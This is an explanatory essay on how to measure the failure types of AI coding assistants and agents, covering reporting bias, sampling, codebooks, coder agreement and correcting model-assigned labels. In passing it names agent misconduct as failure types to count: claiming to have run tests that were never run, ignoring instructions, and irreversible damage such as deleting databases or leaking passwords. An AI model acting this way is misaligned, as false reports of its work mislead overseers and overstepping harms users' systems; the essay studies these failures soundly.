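Developers report only a fifth of the invented APIs they notice, but the share of invented APIs barely changes because each one has a 19 percent overall chance of being reported, which is close to the average. Underreporting distorts the shares only when some types of failure are more likely to be reported than others. If every type had a 5 percent chance of being reported, 95 percent of failures would go unrecorded, but the shares would still be right on average.

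In real catalogues, the researchers' own selection also affects each type's share. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, kept 547 of 16,586 issues, so the share of any type that their screening recognized poorly would shrink further.

### The same reports from a different mix

A researcher who has only the reports would have to run this calculation backward, which is impossible without knowing the chances. The next set of made-up numbers produces exactly the same reports from very different failures:

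| Type | Failures | Noticed | Reported once noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect logic | 200 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Invented API | 100 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 47.5 |
| Insecure code | 750 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Here insecure code makes up 71 percent of the 1,050 failures but still about 4 percent of the reports. For each type of failure, the researcher knows only the number of reports and would need two of the other three numbers to calculate the last. Collecting ten times as many reports would make the 4 percent more precise, but it wouldn't help the researcher find the 15 or the 71 percent.

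Reports do establish a minimum. If 120 separate reports describe genuine logic errors, there were at least 120 logic errors.

Reported counts also show how strong a reporting bias would have to be to reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute 122 bugs to incorrect output and 22 to hallucinated features, a ratio of about 5.5. The two would actually be equally common if a case of incorrect output were 5.5 times as likely to be catalogued as a hallucinated feature. That could easily be true, since developers have little reason to report an invented call. But logic errors are harder to notice, which makes incorrect output less likely to be reported. A ratio of 100 would be much harder to explain by reporting habits alone, unless one type was almost never noticed.

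Reported shares are more trustworthy for comparing failure types that are about equally visible and equally annoying. A developer who can't log in will notice the problem whether the cause is an expired key or a blocked network connection, and has much the same reason to report either. The shares of those two causes probably give some indication of their true frequencies, but comparing either one with the share for insecure code is far riskier.

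### Asking developers about ten bug patterns

The distortions might be small in practice or roughly cancel out. Tambon and colleagues provide a limited test of this. They ran a survey to find out whether the ten patterns in their sample of failed code matched what people encountered in their own work.

The researchers emailed 382 people who had contributed to repositories with AI-generated code or written papers about code generation, and also posted the survey on Reddit. They received 34 responses, 25 from students or academics and only six from people who called themselves developers. Respondents saw a description and an example of each pattern and rated how often they encountered it, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The table compares the average ratings with the patterns' shares for Codex, the strongest of the three models.

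| Pattern | Respondents' average | Share of Codex's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute | 3.47 | 8.50% |
| Missing corner case | 3.23 | 23.53% |
| Prompt-biased code | 3.15 | 7.19% |
| Misinterpretation | 2.91 | 15.03% |
| Incomplete generation | 2.91 | 9.80% |
| Hallucinated object | 2.79 | 10.46% |
| Non-prompted consideration | 2.68 | 11.76% |
| Wrong input type | 2.65 | 2.61% |
| Silly mistake | 2.35 | 7.84% |
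| Syntax error | 2.03 | 3.27% |

The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.47 for Codex, 0.28 for PanGu-Coder and −0.18 for CodeGen.

Tambon and colleagues conclude that the bugs respondents encountered had a similar distribution to those in the Codex sample. They find it plausible that the correlation was highest for Codex, because most respondents used ChatGPT or Codex. Missing corner cases rank near the top in both the survey and the Codex sample, and syntax errors rank near the bottom. Wrong attributes and prompt-biased code (code that solves only the example in the prompt) each rank five places higher in the survey.

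The researchers attribute some of the differences to the test's short prompts, which could easily lead a model to misread the task. The prompts also rarely included an example, so the models had few chances to copy one too closely. This explanation makes sense, but it also means the mix of failures depends on how people write their requests, so shares from a benchmark may not match everyday use even if the researchers label every failure correctly.

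The statistical evidence for a match is weak. With ten categories, a rank correlation normally has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, meaning that two unrelated rankings would produce one at least that strong, positive or negative, less than 5 percent of the time. They would produce a correlation of 0.47 or more, positive or negative, about one time in six. The result also depends heavily on single patterns. Leaving out syntax errors lowers the correlation for Codex to about 0.31.

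Ten categories are too few to tell whether the rankings are related. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly negative relationship to a strong positive one. More respondents would make the averages more precise, but there would still be only ten categories to compare.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show how common the less visible types are, because respondents can count only what they notice. The survey suggests that some types are much easier to notice than others. When Tambon and colleagues asked how hard each pattern was to diagnose, 27 of the 34 respondents gave hallucinated objects the easiest rating, but only two did so for missing corner cases. One respondent commented that they would have missed a corner case themselves because they would have forgotten about IPv6 addresses. Developers are especially likely to overlook a mistake that they would have made too, so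 missing corner cases may be even more common than their second place suggests. Insecure code, which isn't among the ten patterns, is probably overlooked even more often.

### Bug databases and drug side effects

Researchers met similar problems long before coding assistants existed. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) examined the records researchers used to study where bugs come from. A bug database lists the bugs developers have fixed, and a project's history contains the code changes that fixed them. Researchers can link the two automatically only if the developer mentioned the bug's number when saving the change.

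For the Apache web server, developers had left such a link for 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs. They had linked 63 percent of the minor bugs but only 15 percent of the blockers, which make a function unusable with no workaround. If a project fixed 100 of each and linked them at these rates, a researcher relying on the links would find 63 minor bugs and 15 blockers. Blockers would make up 19 percent of that sample, though they were half of the bugs fixed.

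Bird and colleagues had expected the opposite, because developers presumably handle serious bugs with more care. They found the same trend in Gnome and in their own Eclipse data, but not in AspectJ or in an older Eclipse dataset that covered fewer months and used a different method of finding links. The direction of a bias is therefore hard to predict from common sense. Alarming failures may be overrepresented in the issue trackers of coding agents, as Al Hasan and Biswas suspect, but that suspicion needs checking.

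Bird and colleagues could measure this bias because the database also listed the fixed bugs that had no link. Nobody has a comparable list of everything coding assistants get wrong. Bird and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a proper correction is possible only when the bias is known. In the first made-up example, dividing the 7.5 reports of insecure code by the reporting rate, 0.05, gives the true count of 150, but only someone who already knows that rate can do this.

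Medicine has a similar rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from companies, health workers and patients, but warns that nobody can use them to estimate how often side effects occur. The law firm Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* quotes a disclaimer explaining that people may not report every event and that the system lacks information about how often people use each product. Issue trackers for coding agents have both problems.

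Reports can also be wrong. Someone who falls ill after taking a drug may have done so for another reason, and the FDA's system contains duplicates and unverified claims. Similarly, a developer may blame an AI model for a fault in the harness. The reporting model above assumes that every report is genuine, so it understates what can go wrong.

### Shares over time

A catalogue that researchers update every year seems to show which failures are getting worse. But a type's share can rise, as shown earlier, just because other types become rarer. It can even rise while the type itself becomes rarer:

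| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken instructions | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Code faults | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| All failures | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| *Share of broken instructions* | *40%* | *67%* | *75%* |

The agent breaks instructions as often in year 2 as in year 1, and less often in year 3, but the reported share of this failure rises both times. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the agent was breaking instructions more often each year.

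The rate of one type of failure is its share of all failures multiplied by the overall failure rate. Between years 1 and 3, the overall rate falls to two-fifths of its original level, so the agent breaks instructions more often only if broken instructions' share of failures grows more than 2.5-fold. The share grows less than twofold, so the agent breaks instructions less often. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in their session logs, where constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes while the number of episodes per message fell.

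Trends in reports can also appear because people start to notice or report failures more or less often. Suppose a free security scanner appears, and developers' chance of noticing insecure code in the first made-up example rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Reports of insecure code rise from 7.5 to 30, and their share of all reports rises from 4 to 15 percent. A journalist could truthfully write that reports had quadrupled, even though the assistant writes no more insecure code than before.

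News coverage can have a similar effect. In an older explanation of its data, the FDA lists publicity and a product's time on the market among the factors that influence whether people report an event. A widely shared story about a deleted project might prompt other developers to report deletions they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Shares have the advantage of being less affected than raw counts by growth in the number of users. If twice as many people use an assistant for the same kinds of work, reports of every type should roughly double and the shares should stay the same. But new users with different habits would change the shares too.

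### Common failures and costly ones

Even a perfect count of failures wouldn't show which ones matter most, because it would give an invented function that wastes six minutes of a developer's time the same weight as a vulnerability that may do no harm for years and then let somebody steal the customer list.

Suppose that in the first made-up example, each of the 600 logic errors takes an hour to find and fix, and each of the 250 invented APIs takes six minutes. Suppose also that 147 of the 150 insecure results never cause trouble, but the other three lead to break-ins that each take 500 hours to clean up.

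| Type | Total cost | Share of failures | Share of reports | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect logic | 600 hours | 60% | 69% | 28% |
| Invented API | 25 hours | 25% | 27% | 1% |
| Insecure code | 1,500 hours | 15% | 4% | 71% |

Insecure code accounts for the smallest share of reports but by far the largest share of cost. The made-up prices exaggerate the contrast, but faults that are harder to notice could plausibly cost more, because they have more time to spread into other code, corrupt records or attract an attacker.

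In real data, too, the order of failures changes when they are ranked by damage. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, faulty implementation ranks fourth by frequency, at 17.82 percent of episodes. But a quarter of those episodes damaged the code or something else in the system, compared with 8.5 percent of all episodes. Faulty implementation was therefore involved in about 718 of the 1,372 damaging episodes, or roughly half. The exact proportion is uncertain because the model's severity labels were unreliable, as explained earlier.

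Whether damage can be undone matters separately from the hours lost. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of broken code, but may have no way to take back a message to customers or recover a deleted database. The damage affected code or the task at hand in 76 percent of the episodes where it was easily reversed, but in only one of the 11 where it was hard to reverse. Of the other ten, five affected something outside the project, four affected the wider state of the project, and one affected the computer's setup.

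Eleven cases are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that irreversible harm depends more on what an agent can access than on the quality of its code. They also show that ranking failures by average cost can mislead. An agent that wastes ten minutes a day could have the same average cost per task as one that saves time all year and then destroys the only copy of a customer database, but most businesses would much prefer the first.

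### What reported shares can be used for

Reports are good for finding types of failure. A single well-documented case proves that an agent can claim to have run a test when it hasn't, even if this rarely happens. The FDA uses its reports this way, looking for patterns or clusters that might point to unknown risks.

A fairly small number of cases can be enough to build a useful list of failure types. Tambon and colleagues had found eight of their ten patterns after 33 samples and all ten after 133, and the remaining 200 samples added none. Measuring each pattern's share precisely would take many more samples. A list built from user reports can still omit a type that users never notice, so a complete list also needs people who deliberately look for faults.

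Reported shares can also help a toolmaker set priorities for its support staff, who answer the reports. If a fifth of the reports concern failed connections, those failures take up roughly a fifth of the queue, however many other problems go unreported. Zhang and colleagues traced 242 bugs to problems with keys and authentication, and 64 to documentation that led users to set the tool up wrongly. A toolmaker could prevent many of those 64 by correcting a few pages. For this purpose, though, it should count the duplicates that researchers remove, because a problem that a thousand people report deserves attention sooner than one that a single person reports.

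Readers can't use reports to rank models by reliability. Suppose developers give each of two models a million tasks, and each model fails 10,000 times. One model runs in an editor with a button for reporting problems, and users report 2 percent of its failures. Reporting a problem with the other requires a GitHub account, and users report 0.5 percent. The first model gets 200 reports and the second gets 50, even though they are equally reliable. Dividing by the number of tasks doesn't remove the difference, because both models had the same number. Comparing shares doesn't solve the problem either, since logic errors can make up a high share of a model's reports because it makes few errors of other kinds.

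A company also can't use reported shares to estimate the risk of using an assistant. If it wants an agent to rewrite its payment system, it needs to know how likely each task is to introduce a vulnerability, how likely someone is to exploit it, and how much that would cost. It can't work out any of these from the fact that 4 percent of complaints concern security.

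## How to gather failure data

To estimate the risk of using an assistant, a company has to start from all the work the assistant did, including the work nobody complained about. Suppose a company's 500 developers gave a coding agent 40,000 tasks last quarter, and the company wants to know how often the agent got the logic wrong, broke instructions or wrote insecure code. (All this company's numbers are made up.)

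### The unit and the population

The company has to decide what counts as one chance to fail. Messages are a poor unit because a developer who splits a request into three messages triples the number of chances without giving the agent more work. Sessions are uneven too, since one may contain a single task and another ten. A task runs from the developer's request until the developer accepts or abandons the result. Tasks are closest to what the company wants to measure, though somebody has to mark where each one begins and ends.

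The company should also define a failure before anyone looks at the results, because researchers who decide case by case can easily drift toward the answer they expect. If the agent breaks something and repairs it before the developer looks, the company might record the failure separately, since it takes time but never reaches the product. The definition also needs a rule for requirements the developer didn't state, as with the birthday function. The company could count anything that a competent colleague who knew the program's purpose would have sent back.

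The population is all the tasks the result should apply to, here the 40,000. The list of these tasks has to include those that produced no saved code, or the worst failures will be missing. The result will describe this company's work in this quarter, and a company with a different mix of work could get quite different numbers.

### Sampling tasks instead of complaints

The company can't inspect all 40,000 tasks, so it should draw a random sample from the complete list. The proportion of unnoticed failures in a random sample will be about the same as in the full list, which isn't guaranteed with a collection of complaints.

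Complaints are still useful for deciding where to look hardest. Suppose developers objected to something in 4,000 of the tasks. Reviewers examine 300 random tasks from this group and find failures in 240, or 80 percent. They also examine 300 of the other 36,000 and find failures in 15, or 5 percent. Each group's failure rate has to be multiplied by the group's true size:

4,000 × 0.80 + 36,000 × 0.05 = 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000 failed tasks

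The failure rate is therefore about 12.5 percent. Dividing the 255 failures by the 600 inspected tasks would have overstated it at 42.5 percent, because half the inspected tasks came from the group with complaints. By the same calculation, developers never objected to 1,800 of the 5,000 failures. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the same design to measure how often models that audit code dispute the notes they receive from static analysis. The researchers drew 40 answers that an automatic rule had flagged and 40 that it hadn't, then reweighted the results.

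Tasks from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so a sample should take a few tasks from many people. If the company took 20 tasks from each of 50 developers, and the correlation between outcomes for the same developer were 0.1, the 1,000 tasks would give about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)). With the same correlation, two tasks from each of 500 developers would give about as much as 909.

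### What to log

The company should log how much the assistant was used on every task, whether or not the task was sampled. It takes little effort to record several units at once, such as messages, commands run, and lines written and accepted. Researchers can then check whether a comparison between two tools gives the same result in each unit.

The log should also include the date, the model, the version of the tool running it, and the settings, including which actions the agent could take without asking. Researchers usually can't recover these details later. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models, because one of their two collections didn't record which model was used and Claude models gave 94.9 percent of the responses in the other. For 8,631 of their 12,231 IDE sessions, even the product is unknown. The model's name alone isn't enough, since changes to the software around the model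 caused Claude Code's problems in spring 2026.

Tang and colleagues also suggest saving snapshots of the project's state. These would help with the quarter of episodes where the conversation showed a failure but not its cause.

### Building a codebook

Researchers can derive failure types from the cases or take them from an existing scheme. To derive them, researchers usually use open coding. They read the cases without a fixed list of types, describe what went wrong in each, and gradually merge the descriptions into categories.

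For their catalogue of bugs in generated code, Tambon and colleagues had two people separately describe 33 cases. The team then met, merged the descriptions into a first codebook and continued in batches of 50. When a category changed, they relabeled the earlier cases it affected. The process took about 108 person-hours for 333 cases, or roughly 20 minutes per case.

Practice didn't noticeably improve agreement between the two people. Their initial agreement was 79 percent in the pilot, fell to 68 percent in the third batch, and was 78 percent in the last. Some cases are probably hard to classify, however well people know the codebook.

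Open coding can reveal failure types that nobody expected. For example, Tambon and colleagues added their category for unrequested steps only in the second batch after the pilot. But every team ends up with its own list, so its percentages are hard to compare with other teams' results.

A fixed scheme avoids this. The best-known one for software comes from IBM, where Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, sorted defects by the correction they needed:

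| Defect type | What the correction involves |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, requiring a formal design change |
| Interface | How the code calls or exchanges data with other components |
| Checking | Validating data before using it |
| Assignment | A few lines, such as setting a starting value |
| Timing/serialization | Managing shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Library systems, version control or managing changes |
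| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | Reimplementing a procedure without changing the design |

The programmer who fixes a defect usually picks its type and notes whether something was missing or incorrect. "Orthogonal" means that each defect fits only one type. Chillarege and colleagues argue that people make fewer mistakes when they choose from a small set of types, and that describing a fix they just made is more reliable than guessing at which stage of development the defect arose.

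Because the defect types stay the same from project to project, changes in their shares can be informative. In one IBM component, function defects grew to almost half of all defects in the final period of development. Chillarege and colleagues took this as a sign that the component needed another design review more than further testing.

The scheme fits coding assistants only partly. The invented call `pandas.read_jsonl` and a real function called with the wrong arguments would both be interface defects. An agent's false claim that it ran the tests has no defect type, because the scheme covers only software and its documentation. A fault that nobody has corrected can't be given a type until someone works out the correction.

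A sensible compromise is to use open coding on a pilot sample, write down the resulting definitions, and apply them unchanged to a fresh sample. The fresh sample matters because the definitions were written to fit the pilot cases and may fit others less well. The codebook should also list the broader type each category belongs to, so that other teams can compare at least the broad totals.

Category definitions need examples of borderline cases. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source language models, has 60 detailed categories, far more than IBM's eight. The team wrote a definition and borderline examples for each and tested them on 50 issues. Agreement between labelers then exceeded 0.92, so a long list can evidently work if the definitions are precise. Labelers can probably also agree more easily on failures with a technical cause,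 such as a memory allocation error, than on whether an agent misread a request.

### Why existing labels won't do

Issue trackers already come with convenient labels such as "bug" and "feature request". In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked the accuracy of such labels by rereading 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and reclassifying them by written rules. For example, they classified a report of a crash caused by a missing object as a bug and a request for new functionality as a feature request.

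The researchers found that 42.6 percent of all reports were labeled with the wrong type. Of those filed as bugs, 33.8 percent were something else, such as an improvement or a documentation change. These are minimum figures because the second researcher rechecked only the reports that the first considered mislabeled.

Mislabeling depended heavily on which types a tracker offered. In the two projects whose tracker had fewer types, 57 and 60 percent of the feature requests were mislabeled, compared with 0 to 9 percent in the other three. In those two projects, people who wanted to file something other than a bug used the only other label available.

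Similarly, in a study of coding agents, Zhang and colleagues discarded 34 percent of the closed issues labeled as bugs for Claude Code and 47 percent for Gemini CLI, though some were only duplicates or obsolete. Because these shares differ, raw label counts would also have distorted a comparison of the tools.

Checking reports by hand is slow but feasible. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per inspection, or 725 hours in all. At that pace, a random sample of 600 reports, each read by two people, would take 80 hours in total.

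### How much the coders agree

Two people should label at least part of the sample independently. If they can't agree on which cases belong to a failure type, its reported share depends on who did the labeling.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

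Expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two coders look for insecure code in 100 cases. Each marks five, but they agree on only one:

| | B marks it | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
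| A doesn't | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 cases. By chance they would both mark a case 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both leave it unmarked 90.25 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the expected agreement is 90.5 percent:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Researchers disagree about which measure of agreement to report. Tang and colleagues chose percent agreement because kappa can be very low when one label dominates, even if people agree on most cases. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give an example in which two raters agree 90 percent of the time but kappa is −0.05. They recommend the B-statistic, which would be about 0.92 for the table above. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, favors Gwet's AC1, which would be about 0.91 for the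 same table.

Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, pointing out that the lowest possible percent agreement depends on how common a label is. If each coder marks 5 percent of the cases, they can disagree on at most 10 percent, so their agreement can't fall below 90 percent. The 92 percent in the example is nearly the worst possible result. AC1 would still be 0.89 if the coders had not agreed on a single insecure case.

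For rare failure types, Vach and Gerke have the better argument. The coders in the example marked nine different cases between them and agreed on one, so a catalogue shouldn't present their 5 percent as a reliable figure. But kappa alone doesn't show where the coders disagree. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an older proposal to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately. Here the coders' positive agreement is 20 percent (2 × 1 / (5 + 5)) and their negative agreement is 96 percent (2 × 91 / (95 + 95)). Together, these two figures describe the coders' agreement better than any single number. Publishing the table itself is most useful, since readers can calculate every measure from it.

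Percent agreement is also hard to compare between codebooks of different sizes. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorting 100 research papers agreed 66 percent of the time when choosing among 22 research problems and 86 percent when choosing among three approaches. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.68, because chance agreement is much more likely with only three options.

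Baumann and colleagues report both kappa and percent agreement, which is good practice. If cases can have several labels, each failure type also needs its own agreement figure, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises. Otherwise, strong agreement on common types can hide disagreement about rare ones.

### Correcting labels from a model

A language model can label thousands of cases for the price of a few hours of human work, but its mistakes change the measured share of each failure type. The size of the change depends on the model's sensitivity, which is the proportion of genuine cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the proportion of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged.

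Suppose a model looks for insecure code with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 5 percent of the cases. The flagged cases are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models:

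true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

The model flags about twice as many cases for insecure code as actually contain it. In 10,000 cases, 260 would contain insecure code. The model would find 208 of those and wrongly flag 292 of the other 9,740, for a total of 500. When a failure type is rare, even a specificity of 0.97 produces many false alarms, because the 3% error rate applies to almost all the cases.

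To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the same cases without seeing the model's answers. Checking only the cases the model flagged can't reveal the 52 it missed. For a rare type of failure, the corrected share depends mostly on specificity. It would be 1.3 percent if the true specificity were 0.96 and 3.8 percent if it were 0.98.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the model labeled 16,000 cases, and people checked its work on 50 genuine cases and 200 others. The paper's formula would put the true share between 0 and about 5 percent. If people checked 2,000 of the others, the range would shrink to about 1.5 to 3.8 percent. Labeling more cases with the model would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human check. Lee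 and colleagues therefore advise running a small pilot to see which kind of case needs more checking.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction can also mislead when the labeler's accuracy was measured on a different model's output. Suppose assistants A and B both write insecure code in 2.6 percent of cases, but B's style causes more false alarms, so the labeler's specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.95 for B. The labeler then flags about 7 percent of B's cases. Correcting this with A's figures gives 5.1 percent, so B appears to write insecure code about twice as often as A.

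Such differences occur in practice. Fiedler had a model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one subject, a comparison that used the same correction for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Anyone who compares assistants should therefore check the labeler separately on each. When the labeler is close to guessing, the formula also divides by a number near zero, and no correction can make the result reliable.

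Labels can be biased even when the agreement score is high. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a model scored 80 cases that people had also scored. The two sets of scores agreed most on how much context a developer's prompt contained, but the model's scores there were on average 0.45 points lower than the people's. Agreement was lowest on how well the prompt covered verification, where the model's errors went in both directions and nearly canceled out. Errors that cancel out distort an average or a share less than errors that mostly go one way.

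Researchers who test many labelers and choose the best should also measure its accuracy on cases they didn't use to choose it. Baumann and colleagues, for example, tested 9 to 11 models with two to four versions of each prompt against 100 human labels. With some 30 combinations, part of the best one's accuracy on those 100 cases will be due to chance.

### How many cases to examine

Tambon and colleagues calculated that they needed 323 of their 1,997 failing samples for a margin of error of 5 points at 95 percent confidence. In a random sample of *n* cases, the standard error of a share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 percent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Setting this distance equal to the margin *e* and solving for *n* gives

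*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The true share is unknown, so researchers usually assume 50 percent, which requires the largest sample:

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

This holds for a very large population. With only 1,997 cases, the sample covers a substantial part of the whole, which leaves less to estimate:

384.2 / (1 + 383.2 / 1,997) ≈ 322.3, rounded up to 323

Zhang and colleagues assumed a share of 20 percent, which reduced the sample they needed for Claude Code from 331 bugs to 223. That assumption is too optimistic for any bug type with a share between 20 and 80 percent, and functionality bugs made up 67 percent. It did no harm, because they used the sample only to develop categories and then labeled all the bugs.

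A margin of 5 percentage points is fine for a failure type that makes up 40 percent of cases but almost useless for one that makes up 1 percent. If 20 of the 1,997 cases were of such a rare type, a sample of 323 would contain about three on average, and about 3 percent of such samples would contain none. Researchers would need about 1,500 cases from a large population to measure a 1 percent share to within half a percentage point.

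A failure may still occur even if a sample contains no cases of it. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero cases in *n* tasks are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. If the company inspects 300 random tasks and finds no destroyed data, the true rate could still be 1 percent, or 400 of the quarter's 40,000 tasks. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need to inspect about 30,000 tasks and find no cases.

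Nobody can inspect 30,000 tasks by hand, but the company can have software check every task for failures that leave a clear trace, such as deleted files. Its reviewers can then look only for the failures that software can't detect.

### Finding silent failures

To find failures that nobody noticed, the company should audit a random sample of the code its developers accepted. The reviewers need the original request, permission to run and attack the program, and enough time to write new tests. Ideally, they had no part in the work. They are more likely to catch the bug in the birthday function and the security flaw in the customer search if they get a list of awkward inputs, such as leap days and names with apostrophes.

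Developers also repair many failures by hand without telling the agent. To count these, the company can ask each developer at random moments, perhaps twice a week, whether anything went wrong in the last task they gave the assistant and whether they fixed it themselves. Developers remember the last hour much better than they remember a whole year. Because the moments are random, the company can also use the answers to estimate how often these failures happen. It should record unanswered questions too, since developers who are busy fixing an agent's mistakes may be the least likely to reply.

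Neither method finds everything, but two independent searches of the same code can show roughly how much both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. If the second reviewer catches 30 percent of all faults, the 30 on that reviewer's list imply a total of about 100:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

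The two reviewers found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and count the marked ones in the next.

The method assumes that a fault on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. This is rarely quite true, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each reviewer finds 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each list will have about 45 faults, and the two lists will share about 32.5, so the estimate will be 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. When reviewers work alike, the estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum.

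Using two very different methods can make the estimated total far too high. For example, if functional tests mostly find crashes and a security scanner mostly finds vulnerabilities, their lists will hardly overlap. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, so somebody has to confirm every fault before the estimate is made. Estimating each failure type separately helps, but the formula can't reveal a type that neither method can detect.

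### A comparison with human work

To judge whether it would be better off without the agent, the company needs to compare the agent's 12.5 percent failure rate with that of developers who do the same kind of work themselves.

The company could randomly decide, for each new task, whether the developer may use the agent. This spreads easy and hard tasks evenly over the two groups, whereas a comparison of existing AI-written and human-written code can be skewed because developers choose which tasks to hand over. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a change came from, so somebody has to remove the marks that agents leave in commit records. Developers should also write down each task before it is assigned to a group, or they may describe it differently depending on the group.

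Detecting a small difference in failure rates requires a large sample. If people fail at 10 percent of tasks and the agent at 12 percent, a company would need about 3,800 tasks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could detect a large gap, such as a doubling of the failure rate.

Researchers should judge agents and people by the same codebook, including the failure types that concern conduct. People also ignore instructions and say they have tested things they haven't, and without a figure for how often they do, the agents' figure is hard to interpret.

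### What to publish

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to disclose such things as model versions, prompts and limitations. A catalogue of failures needs some further details before others can check it or combine it with their own data:

- the population, the sampling method, and how many cases the researchers removed at each stage and why
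- the number of failures of each type, along with the exposure in several units, so that readers can calculate both shares and rates
- the model, tool version, settings and dates
- the codebook with its borderline examples, and the full prompts for any model that assigned labels
- each coder's labels from before they discussed their disagreements
- the labeling model's sensitivity and specificity for each type, with both the raw and the corrected shares
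- confidence intervals that allow for several tasks coming from the same developer
- the kinds of failure that the method could not have found.

Small changes to a prompt can substantially change the final counts. When Tang and colleagues shortened the instructions for discarding unsupported records, leaving out a few definitions, the model kept 74 percent of the records instead of 56 percent. They checked 30 of the additional records by hand, and 27 were false alarms. Readers could not detect this effect from the final counts alone.

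### The privacy cost

Session logs are the most informative data but also the most sensitive, because they can contain passwords, customer records, a company's unpublished code and whatever a frustrated developer types at an agent. Tang and colleagues used only logs that developers had chosen to make public, and removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials from the episodes they extracted. They published their labels and details of each session but left out quotations from projects whose licenses don't clearly permit reuse. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the totals, but can check the labels against the original words only for some projects.

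Asking for consent protects developers but brings back a selection problem, since those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Logging everyone by default avoids this, but developers who know that a manager can read their sessions may stop complaining to the agent or move delicate work elsewhere. Both approaches miss some failures, but a company can reduce the problem by keeping the logs away from managers, deleting them after a fixed period, and asking everyone for basic counts but only volunteers for full conversations. It can then compare the volunteers' counts with everyone else's to get some idea of how much the two groups differ.

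Software on the developer's own machine could also count the failures and send only totals, which would keep private code private. But outsiders couldn't then check whether it had classified the failures correctly. Even removing secrets from logs can hide failures. If an agent copies a password into a public file, researchers reading the redacted log may not be able to tell that the text was a password, so they could miss one of the failures that most need counting.
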